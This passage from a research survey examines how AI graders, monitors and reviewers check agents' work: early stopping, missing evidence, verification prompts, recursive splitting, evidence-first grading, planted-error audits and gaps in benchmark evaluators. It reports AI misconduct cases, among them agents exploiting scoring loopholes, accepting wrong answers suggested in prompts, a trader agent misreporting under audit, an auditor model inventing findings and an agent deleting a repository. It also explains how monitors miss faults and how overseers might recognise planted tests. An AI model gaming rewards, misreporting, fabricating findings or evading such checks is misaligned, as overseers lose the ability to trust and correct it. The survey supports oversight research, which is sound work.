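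The trained Judge was wrong in 18.6% of cases and tried to probe in only 4.28%, so at least three-quarters of its errors came in cases where it never tried to probe. This could suggest a lot of early stopping, but probing might not have prevented those errors. The Judge may have misread a screenshot that contained the answer, or the Probe may have been unable to find the evidence. Forcing a probe in a random sample of the cases where the Judge would have stopped would show how many errors it could have avoided.

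When the researchers instead took the Probe away, the trained 4B Judge's agreement on desktop tasks fell from 82.00% to 74.09%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a Judge that is uncertain and can't probe counts as wrong. Still, it shows that the Judge was using the Probe in at least about 8% of the desktop cases, more often than when it supplied rewards to the agent. Most of the benefit came from the first round of probing.

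Rewards from the trained Judge also seem to have improved the agent slightly more than rewards from the untrained one. Before training, the agent solved 43.93% of 280 tasks in at least one of four attempts. This rose to 45.71% after training with the untrained Judge's rewards and 47.14% with the trained Judge's. On the 74 of these tasks that used several applications, which the agent hadn't practiced, the figures were 17.57%, 20.27% and 22.97%. The trained Judge's advantage is only four tasks out of 280, two of them among the 74, so a repeat of the training could easily give a different ranking.

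### Searching for too long

GPT-5.4 sometimes made the opposite mistake. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation, and the agent had left at least one slide without them. GPT-5.4 had the Probe compare all the slides, and the Probe kept scrolling without settling the question. The trained Judge had the Probe look for a slide without notes, and returned "failure" as soon as the Probe found one. In the 33 cases with hidden evidence, 16.2% of the Probe actions that GPT-5.4 requested were aimless scrolling or waiting, compared with 5.5% for the trained Judge.

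*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found a similar problem in small agents that search for information. After judging five search results in a row useless, the agents stopped searching and answered on at most 3% of questions. Forcing them to stop improved their scores, especially on true-or-false claims, where a guess is right half the time. When the useless results were on the right topic and so harder to dismiss, the agents stopped on 2% to 23% of questions.

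These agents had already judged the results useless but rarely acted on that judgment. A grader can therefore be poor at deciding when to stop without tending to do too little. Telling such a grader to check more could make it even more likely to check for too long.

### When the grader already has the evidence

Further searching can correct a verdict only if missing evidence caused the error. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by separately recording which passages a fact-checking system retrieved, whether it searched again, and what verdict it drew from the passages. They gave 293 claims from three collections to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. In the simplest procedure, the model searched once and judged the claim using up to eight passages. In others, it could ask for missing facts, plan a series of questions, or act as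 an agent that chose its own searches and said when it was finished.

The researchers began with small stores of passages selected for their relevance. A single search returned complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The more elaborate procedures used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy.

After a single search, 34 claims that were actually supported or refuted ended up labeled "not enough information". The model had received all the evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of those. For example, one passage called a film science fiction, but the model would not infer that the film wasn't horror. The model reached a verdict on the other 18, but an automatic rule overturned it.

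One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model read a sentence that contradicted this and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then answered "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". Another rule reviewed claims about what someone had said. It withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right. One of its triggers was the word "declared" in a claim about when a county had its first coronavirus case. Together, the rules reduced correct verdicts on 100 real-world claims from 71 to 65. If you saw only the final verdicts, these errors would look like a grader giving up too easily.

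The agent's logs contain a better possible example of early stopping. On the real-world claims, the agent always reported that it was finished, although in 31 of 100 cases it still listed an open question. It passed along complete evidence for only 78 claims, compared with 99 when the procedure was a single search. Each procedure was right on 65 claims, so the missing evidence doesn't seem to have reduced overall accuracy.

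The researchers then replaced the small stores with full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The single-search procedure's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the set of claims. The agent searched longer than it had before. It reached its step limit on 103 of the 293 claims, stopped after repeating an action on 71, and declared itself finished on 119.

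This extra searching did not give the model more of the right evidence. For 128 Wikipedia claims with known evidence, a single search returned a complete set of evidence 109 times. The agent found a complete set 98 times but kept it only 85 times. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search (95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher).

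The study used one small model for nearly all of this, and a stronger one might search more effectively. The model was also inconsistent, changing 20 of its 293 verdicts when the researchers repeated the single-search procedure on the small stores with identical requests. But the results show why the number of searches is a poor measure of verification effort, since an agent can search many times and still discard what it needs.

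### Access to the finished files

In other cases, the grader lacks evidence because its designer didn't provide it. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with different kinds of access to an agent's work. The agents had produced spreadsheets, presentations and other files for 24 investment-banking tasks. Bankers judged this work against 2,464 criteria and found that it met about two-thirds of them. A second set contained 396 judgments on personal tasks such as managing schedules and contacting people.

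All four graders in the table used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Grader | What it could examine | Errors on banking tasks | Errors on personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The files themselves, choosing what to open and run | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the agent's actions, but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through a planned sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

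Access to files was clearly not enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge had it and still made the most errors on the banking tasks. AutoRubric had no file access but did nearly as well as Gandalf, probably because the record of an agent's actions includes much of what the agent wrote into the files. Gandalf's lead was larger on checks that depend on the finished product. When a criterion required recalculating a figure, AutoRubric was wrong 11.8% of the time and Gandalf 7.0%. For accounting conventions, the error rates were 16.2% and 10.9%. But when the grader had to trace a value from one part of the work to another, Gandalf did slightly worse, with an error rate of 15.4% compared with AutoRubric's 14.1%.

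Agent-as-a-Judge wrongly passed about 36% of the unmet banking criteria, while Gandalf passed about 14%. Both used the same model, which could evidently catch many faults that it missed inside Agent-as-a-Judge. This suggests that something other than inability caused those misses, but the two systems also differ in their tools, their instructions and how they choose what to inspect. Dücker and colleagues say that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one feature.

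Changing the model inside Gandalf mostly changed how strict it was. On the banking tasks, Gandalf made 92 fewer false passes per run with GPT-6.1 Sol than with Gemini 3 Flash, but 155 more false alarms.

A grader with a long list of criteria might also check each one less carefully. Gandalf normally graded about 51 banking criteria per session. Reducing this to 16 raised its F1, a score that rewards finding unmet criteria and penalizes false alarms, from 0.862 to 0.880, but cost about 2.5 times as much. With four criteria per session, F1 was 0.870 and the cost was seven times the original. If Gandalf was skimping on long lists, the effect was small. Sauron, a grader described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), avoids some of this cost by investigating once for all the criteria but judging each one separately.

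### Finding the right part of a long record

A computer-use agent may take hundreds of steps, and the decisive screenshot can be anywhere among them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how several graders choose which screenshots to examine. WebVoyager's grader receives all the screenshots, or the last 30 if there are too many. WebJudge selects the screenshots that seem most relevant to the task. The paper's own grader, the Universal Verifier, scores every screenshot against every criterion and then examines the most relevant ones for each criterion.

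The model in the Universal Verifier therefore can't stop reading halfway through the record. The verifier wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. The systems also differ in other ways, so better coverage of the screenshots can't explain the whole difference. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human judgments during development. They found, for instance, that a model that wrote and applied the criteria in one step tended to fit them to what the agent had done.

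### How much a monitor should judge at once

A monitor that must approve actions before they run can judge each action separately or several together. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* tested this with pairs of plans that differed only in their last action. One plan ended with a correct action, and the other ended with an error that the researchers had planted and the software would still accept, such as canceling a different customer's order. Six monitors saw the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of retail tasks.

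| Actions judged together | Faulty plans caught | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% |

All six monitors were best at telling sound plans from faulty ones when they judged one or two actions at a time, both on the retail tasks and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which agents write programs that use several apps. Catch rates were higher with longer stretches, but with eight actions at a time, Llama rejected nearly everything and the other five monitors rejected every sound retail plan. The retail percentages are uncertain because there were only 31 sound retail plans, but AppWorld had 200 and showed the same general pattern.

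Much of the problem was missing evidence. When a monitor judged eight actions together, none of them had run yet, so it couldn't see the results of earlier steps. It might have to approve a change to an order without seeing the lookup that confirmed the order number. When the researchers gave Llama the results that the earlier actions would have produced, it rejected 29.0% of sound eight-action retail plans, down from 93.5%. Adding filler text instead had no such effect. On AppWorld, supplying the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

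Early stopping probably doesn't explain this pattern, because a monitor that skips actions should pass too many plans, not reject them. Another of the study's results fits early stopping better. Qwen2.5 14B caught only 23.7% of errors in the fourth of eight actions but all of those in the last, so it may have neglected the middle of the plan. Its perfect score on the last action means little, though, because it also rejected every sound plan of that length.

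The experiment therefore separates missing evidence from other causes well, but it doesn't separate low effort from low ability, because nobody measured which actions the monitors examined.

### Asking a monitor for evidence

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 responses. Half contained misconduct, and each of those was paired with a harmless response to the same request. The misconduct included writing insecure code, accepting a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and exploiting a loophole in how a task would be scored. The monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misconduct. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

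The researchers gave the monitors two kinds of instruction. One asked only whether there was misconduct. The other asked for its type, its severity and exact quotations as evidence. Here are the results for four older models:

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with quotations | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
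| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3 14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four models missed less misconduct when they had to quote evidence. But for the first three, false alarms rose by more than misses fell, so they became more suspicious without becoming better at recognizing misconduct. The extra false alarms would be a serious problem in deployment, where misconduct is presumably much rarer than in the benchmark. Only Qwen3 14B improved on both measures, as one would expect from better checking.

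Even Qwen's improvement may have come from a clearer description of the job rather than greater effort. The longer instruction also defined the target more broadly, asking for anything that could make the response less safe or reliable, and told the monitor to be conservative. AutoMonitor-Bench measures whether a monitor reaches the right verdict, so it can't show whether a monitor that missed something failed to examine it or failed to recognize it.

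Yang and colleagues also tried training. After Qwen3 4B was trained on insecure code, its miss rate for that kind of misconduct fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate for code that exploited loopholes rose to 86%. The same training raised the larger Qwen3 8B's miss rate on loopholes in code from 43.3% to 89.9%, while its false alarm rate on those tasks fell from 46.6% to 1.0%. Before training, the 8B model flagged bad and harmless code almost equally often, and afterward it rarely flagged either. Training seems to have made it much less willing to flag this kind of code, rather than teaching it to look for one fault and ignore the other. Its ability to tell bad code from harmless code seems to have changed little.

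## What makes AI overseers check more, and what it costs

An overseer that catches more faults can also raise many more false alarms, as most of the monitors that had to quote evidence did. Comparing interventions therefore requires knowing how many faults the overseer catches, how much sound work it wrongly flags and how much computation it uses. Most studies leave out at least one of these.

### Telling the overseer to verify

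The simplest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. The August 2026 audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* tested this on 55 conference papers containing 145 planted errors. The reviewers were two old open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. They reviewed each paper three times in every condition, with and without its figures. An error counted as found only if the review identified its location and what was wrong.

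The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. Detection rose to 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and claims about figures against the figures themselves.

| Reviewer and material | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
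| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Even with the prompt, about 78% of the errors went undetected, and only about one in nine of the errors missed before were caught. The prompt also listed the kinds of comparison that would expose many of the planted errors, so some of the gain may have come from a clearer description of the task. The prompt might help less with other errors.

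The study tested its verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so it gives no false alarm rate. It also doesn't report how much computation was used. A longer prompt adds very little computation itself, but the reviews it produces may also be longer.

An instruction can work much better when the grader clearly has the ability and something specific is holding it back. For example, warning Gemini about gaps in a record restored nearly all the catches it had lost.

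### Asking the same model again, or a different one

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. It tested seven models on about 30 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The results show how many tasks the agents solved and what this cost, but not how many errors the checks caught or how often they flagged sound code.

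| Added check | Terminal-Bench, change in points | SWE-bench, change in points | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

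The separate reviewer was an inexpensive model that started without the agent's conversation and could run the code. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in a log, tested it and declared it finished. The reviewer then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent had made an effort to check its work, but its tests had not included that case.

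Extra checking sometimes did harm. An agent told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test and failed a task it had passed without those instructions.

Using four reviewers instead of one slightly raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved, from 62.7% to 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost. On average, a separate reviewer worked better than making the agent recheck its own work, although results varied considerably between models.

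### Splitting the work into smaller pieces

An overseer prompted to verify can still choose where to look. The October 2026 paper *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a method that limits this choice. A model called the error proposer examines the whole solution, then splits it in two and examines each half. It repeats this on each half until it reaches a set depth or judges a part too small to divide. The model can always see the complete solution, but the software sets which part it focuses on.

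The proposer might split the divisibility problem after step 5, and then split steps 6 to 10 into steps 6 and 7 and steps 8 to 10. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven inspections, three of which include step 7, so the proposer has three chances to notice the error there. More inspections also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the proposer wrongly reported an error in 10% of sound solutions at each inspection, then over seven independent inspections it would raise at least one false alarm on 52% of sound solutions.

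The method therefore gives every proposed error to a separate error validator, which judges 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the software rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

The researchers compared this with having the same model judge the whole solution 16 times and counting the votes. The table shows the share of faulty solutions each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5% of sound ones.

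| Problems | GPT-OSS-120B, voting | GPT-OSS-120B, splitting | GPT-5 mini, voting | GPT-5 mini, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition mathematics) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| Hard2Verify (competition mathematics) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research mathematics) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first two rounds of splitting. Training the validator raised GPT-OSS-120B's results to 89.6% on Putnam100 and 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, but did not raise them on Hard2Verify.

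These comparisons cover all three measures. Splitting normally takes more computation than 16 votes, but on FirstProof-Eval, GPT-OSS-120B did better with splitting than with voting at every token budget the researchers tried. Additional votes, which repeat the same broad check of the whole solution, eventually stopped helping, so how the model used its tokens evidently mattered.

The model could recognize many faults it had missed when judging whole solutions, so it had some unused ability. But the experiment doesn't isolate early stopping, because a narrow question is also easier than a broad one. The percentages are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to report results, while a deployed grader would have to set it in advance.

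The researchers also ran the method with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions still held. In another paper, it found a mistake that 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed. These cases show that the method can find real errors, but not how many false alarms it raises.

Overloading an auditor can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searched academic documents for planted absurdities. When it had more documents than it could process, it invented plausible absurdities. Smaller tasks might therefore reduce both kinds of error, although Gandalf gained little from shorter lists of criteria.

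### Making the reviewer finish reading

Developers can also set conditions that an overseer must meet before it stops. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers. During training, the model lost reward if it tried to finish before reading all the main sections. It also had to keep a log of claims, questions and findings, and the software rejected any strength or weakness that didn't cite an entry in the log.

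ProReviewer found 27% of 115 planted errors, one per paper. The best competing system, which used a model with 397 billion parameters, found 21%, or only about seven fewer errors. A reviewer with the same base model and kinds of reward as ProReviewer, but a different procedure, is a closer comparison. It found 17%. The researchers didn't test the reading requirement separately, so the log may account for most of the improvement.

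Fang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test. In a separate audit of 120 review points, people found that 84.2% rested on log entries that supported the point and matched the paper. ProReviewer used more tokens than simpler reviewers, but its reviews still scored higher when all systems had equal budgets.

ProReviewer sometimes recorded a planted error in its log but left it out of the review. A rule about reading can't prevent this, because the model had already found the error.

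### Requiring evidence before a verdict

Sauron, the grader from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, is stricter and doesn't accept a verdict until confirmed evidence supports it. Suppose an AI assistant has updated a household spending report, and one criterion is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data. Sauron works as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence.
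2. An investigator model searches the finished files and the record of the assistant's actions, reading a limited amount at a time. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a claim, with the exact location of its source.
4. The software retrieves the source. It compares exact values itself. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the source and decides whether the source supports it. Unsupported claims go back to the investigator with a reason.
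5. The investigator proposes a verdict and cites the confirmed claims. The system sends the verdict back if the claims don't support it. When the investigator is handling many criteria at once, another check makes sure that a pass on "all" or "every" item rests on evidence about the whole set.
6. If the budget runs out before the investigator reaches an acceptable verdict, Sauron marks the criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing.

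The investigator has instructions to finish as early as the evidence allows, because each extra turn costs money. It may stop early once it has evidence that survives the checks, but an unsupported impression that the work looks fine would not survive them.

The researchers tested Sauron on 637 pairs of records from an AI assistant. One record in each pair had a planted fault, and the other was a clean version. All the graders in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol and could examine the record of the assistant's actions.

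| Grader | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| AutoRubric | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Gandalf | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

Sauron did best on both kinds of error and cost less than two of the three alternatives. However, the people who built Sauron also designed this test. Some of the planted faults were conflicts between the assistant's actions and the final files, which Sauron is specifically instructed to look for.

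Sauron's performance seems to depend much more on access to the record of the assistant's actions than on confirming each claim. Removing the record lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.81. Keeping the record but removing the checks on claims lowered F1 only to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. The checks might be more valuable for a weaker model that makes more unsupported claims.

More evidence also can't settle what a criterion means. In another test, Sauron disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion. In most of them, Sauron was stricter than the humans.

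### Letting a program decide

Sauron still uses models to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final decision to an ordinary program.

Before any checks run, one model breaks an agent's work into claims. Another writes the conditions for success from the task description. It doesn't see the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal. A critic then looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. For each condition, one model proposes a test, another runs it and a third reviews the result.

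The program combines the results under fixed rules. It counts the work as verified only if every essential condition has a successful test. A crashed test doesn't count as support, and if the only support comes from the record of the agent's own run, the work remains "unverified". A model that stops early therefore can't simply pass the work, but bad work can still pass if the model writes poor conditions or accepts a poor test.

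Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 36 programming tasks with both passing and failing attempts. It succeeded on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a grader that used the same model to score the attempts. The comparison may favor the new system because a task counted as a success if a good attempt was among those ranked first, and a system that sorts attempts into a few categories is more likely to produce ties. A version of the scoring method that used a different model had already succeeded on about 28 tasks.

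The six failures had three causes. In two tasks, the system accepted bad work after comparing it with material the agent had left behind. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive tests.

In the system's best example of thorough checking, the verifier tested an eigenvalue program that had received full marks on the benchmark. It tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program gave a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary rounding bug, since the matrix combined entries near 1 with entries of about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

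With the verifier attached, an agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. The agent working alone didn't get the same extra computation, so some of the improvement may have come from additional attempts. The results cover choosing and completing work, and don't include separate rates for faults caught and false alarms.

### Running the product

A grader that only reads a game's code may miss that the screen freezes between levels. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent take 30 actions in each application, such as clicking, typing and moving the mouse. They gave the grader the resulting screenshots as well as the code.

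On 412 requirements for games, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, accuracy rose from 77.0% with code alone to 81.6% when the grader also played the games. That is only 3.2 points above the 78.4% that a grader would have scored by always answering "broken", since 323 of the requirements were broken. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the grader caught more faults or raised fewer false alarms. Most of the faults came from players' complaints, which favors a grader that plays the games too.

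The difference was larger when the agent used the checks to repair its work. It fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when it had feedback from the code alone.

Chi and colleagues also asked graders to predict which of two websites a user would prefer. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time with only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% after interacting with the websites. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve significantly.

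Interaction can require many model calls, because the usual method calls a model before every action. Another method plans all the actions in one call, and a third clicks and types at random without calling a model. Even random interaction provided part of the benefit on the preference task, which suggests that some of the improvement comes from seeing the product in use, however the actions are chosen. Running the product mainly addresses missing evidence, and a grader with good screenshots can still ignore them.

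### Random spot checks

Checking every claim may be unnecessary if the possibility of an audit deters an agent from making false ones. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) simulated this with two agents based on GPT-4.1, now an old model. A trader proposed a deal and made claims about it, for example that its risk was within the limit. A risk manager audited 30% of the proposals, checking one, two or all four types of claim against the truth. Each setting had 1,000 proposals.

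| Claims checked per audit | Audit failure rate | Approved deals that broke the rules | Borderline sound deals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% | 98% |

Checking one random claim produced almost the same outcomes as checking all four. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the possibility of a check deterred the trader from misreporting, but the results give very little support for this. The single-claim audits never found a problem, and in another part of the experiment, fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules even without audits.

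The paper's own model also predicts that these audits would be too weak. In the standard setting, the trader gained 1 if a bad deal was approved and lost 2 if an audit exposed it. If false and honest reports take equal effort to write, deterrence requires at least a one-in-three chance of detection. Auditing 30% of proposals can't provide that, even if every audit is perfect. The trader probably didn't try to cheat very often.

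The simulation also tested the agent making the proposals, and its auditor always knew the truth. To test an overseer, someone else would have to review a random sample of its verdicts. This is slow when faults are rare. If 1% of the work an overseer passes is faulty, a reviewer has to examine an average of 100 passed items to find one mistake.

### Planted errors in routine use

Planting errors would give developers known mistakes much faster. A developer could take work whose correct verdict is known, add one error to a copy, and mix both versions into the overseer's normal work. The developer could use the unaltered versions to measure false alarms. Software would have to remove the test cases before they affected a user, a benchmark score or a training run. To test a monitor, replaying a recorded run with a planted bad action would be safer than letting an agent carry one out.

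Suppose 1% of an overseer's 10,000 jobs contain a planted fault. If it catches 80 of these 100 faults, the margin of error on its catch rate is about eight percentage points. The developer would notice if the overseer had nearly stopped checking but could easily miss a small decline.

These tests don't by themselves make an overseer more careful, because a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from failing them. The developer has to train it on the results, change its procedure, or tell it that some cases are tests and see whether that helps. The overseer also must not be able to identify the tests, as in Rahman's scheme.

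Planted errors can be recognizable because they don't fit the surrounding work. A natural mistake often carries through to later steps. In the divisibility problem, for example, the wrong multiple leads to a count of 16 and an answer of 750. If a developer instead changed only "multiples of 30" to "multiples of 60" in a correct solution, the next step would still give a count of 33, and an overseer could find the error from the mismatch without understanding common multiples. The audit of manuscript review left in contradictions of this kind so that reviewers had some way to detect the errors.

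Overseers can also recognize the errors from how developers produced them. The errors may come from one model with a distinctive style, repeat the same few types, or sit in files with unusual names or dates. In the manuscript audit, Pixtral proposed the errors and was also one of the two reviewers, and it found more of them than Qwen, the other reviewer. Pixtral may have been the better reviewer, but it may also have been good at spotting the kinds of error it would invent.

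No one seems to have published measurements of whether overseers can tell planted errors from natural ones in routine use. Researchers could test this by giving a model a mixture of both and asking it to sort them. If it did no better than chance, the planted errors would be reasonably well disguised. Researchers should also compare how often overseers catch planted and natural errors of similar difficulty.

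A high score on planted faults doesn't guarantee a similar score on real ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of planted faults but located only 73% and 43% of the errors that people had marked in two sets of real agent failures. The gap doesn't measure recognizability, because the tests were too different. On the real failures, Sauron had to find the exact place in the record and had no access to the finished files.

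*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) comes fairly close to routine testing. Wu built an observer that reads a working AI system's output each day and looks for errors that seem plausible. It uses five fixed rules to check for signs of past incidents. If any rule matches, an AI grader examines the output, and the software discards any evidence the grader quotes that doesn't appear word for word in that output.

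Wu tested each rule by turning it off and confirming that the past incident it guarded against then went undetected. With the rules on, the observer caught all six known cases and raised no alarms on four clean ones, but it missed all four cases with new patterns. Sixteen of the system's 24 past incidents had left no trace in the output, so reading it more closely wouldn't have caught them.

The observer flagged nothing during 12 days of live operation, so Wu reports its live precision, the share of its flags that were correct, as undefined. There may have been no faults, or the observer may have missed them. During development, one version had been connected in a way that made it do nothing, and no one was alerted. Planting a few faults in the live output would have helped show whether the observer was working, but Wu tested the rules only on stored examples.

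### Matching the intervention to the failure

The table includes interventions from earlier experiments. "Strong" here means a study measured faults caught and false alarms under controlled conditions, even if it covered only one kind of work.

| Intervention | Cause of failure it mainly addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to verify | The overseer didn't look | Moderate for catching more errors; none on false alarms in the manuscript audit |
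| Warning that a record may be incomplete | The overseer relied on the record instead of the texts | Strong for some models, on one collection of documents |
| Larger reasoning budget | The overseer had too little room to work | Moderate up to a point; weak for further increases |
| Separate reviewer | The first model didn't think of the right test | Moderate for completing tasks; no separate figures for faults caught and false alarms |
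| Recursive splitting with an error validator | The overseer didn't examine every part, or found the whole too hard | Strong in mathematics, including at equal token budgets |
| Having to read every section and cite a log | The overseer skipped material | Weak to moderate; nobody tested the reading requirement separately |
| Evidence required before a verdict | The overseer lacked evidence or drew an unsupported conclusion | Strong for Sauron as a whole; moderate for a small effect of the requirement itself |
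| Running the product | The overseer lacked evidence | Moderate for repairs; weak for better verdicts |
| Training an overseer when to stop | The overseer chose badly between looking further and deciding | Moderate for lower cost; weaker for accuracy |
| Random spot checks | The agent under review had a reason to misreport | Very weak |
| Routine planted errors | Nobody knew that the overseer had stopped looking | Good theoretical case; no direct test in routine use |

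## What early stopping means for training and supervising capable AI

Many of the graders that score and train AI agents are ordinary programs. They always run every check on their list, but they still pass faulty work if nobody wrote the check that would catch it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in the official evaluators of six benchmarks.

### Checks that nobody wrote

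Their most detailed audit covered 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist work such as data processing and option pricing. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of evaluator code and reported 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute each one, and any doubt counted against the finding. Of the 158 defects that survived, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Another 19 were checks that the task required but the evaluator lacked, and the rest were crashes or inconsistent results.

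The researchers tested 70 of the findings with counterexamples. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2. The other 32 were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks. The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. The split between lenient and strict is less certain because it includes untested findings.

Some evaluators left large gaps in their checks. One evaluator for a data-processing task compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Another searched a statistical script for five text patterns without running it, so it passed a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

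The audit found similar gaps elsewhere. On τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the researchers made small changes to correct solutions, such as leaving out one step. The evaluator caught every mistake on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33 it caught 53% of them on average, and on 23 it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, solutions to 36 of 106 tasks still got full marks after the researchers removed one block of changes from the correct solution.

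None of these programs satisficed as an AI grader can. Running them longer wouldn't change their verdicts, because the missing checks were never written. The person or model that wrote the evaluator may have satisficed by settling for a test that looked good enough. A developer can discover that a check is missing by reading the code, then add it once for all later runs. An AI grader with complete instructions may check a requirement on one run and skip it on the next, so the developer has to keep testing the grader.

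In one of the audit's examples, a model settled for a weak test when it could write a better one. Given ordinary instructions, the model GLM-5.2 wrote an evaluator for programs that locate damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The evaluator checked only the form of the answer, such as whether it was a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the center. Given instructions from Veritas, a system for generating evaluators, the same model wrote one that simulated damage at known points and rejected the placeholder. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their system, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

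AI-written evaluators were sometimes too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's evaluators accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions, though they also rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing.

Official evaluators can also mark good work as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the evaluator had rejected an acceptable result, and in 7 the task was broken. The judgments were difficult, and on 104 of the attempts, estimates of the share of wrong verdicts by two AI models and two groups of people ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The study included no attempts that had passed, so it can't show whether these evaluators are more often too strict or too lenient.

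### What a shallow grader teaches

If an evaluator that gives full marks to random numbers supplies the training reward, training makes random numbers more likely.

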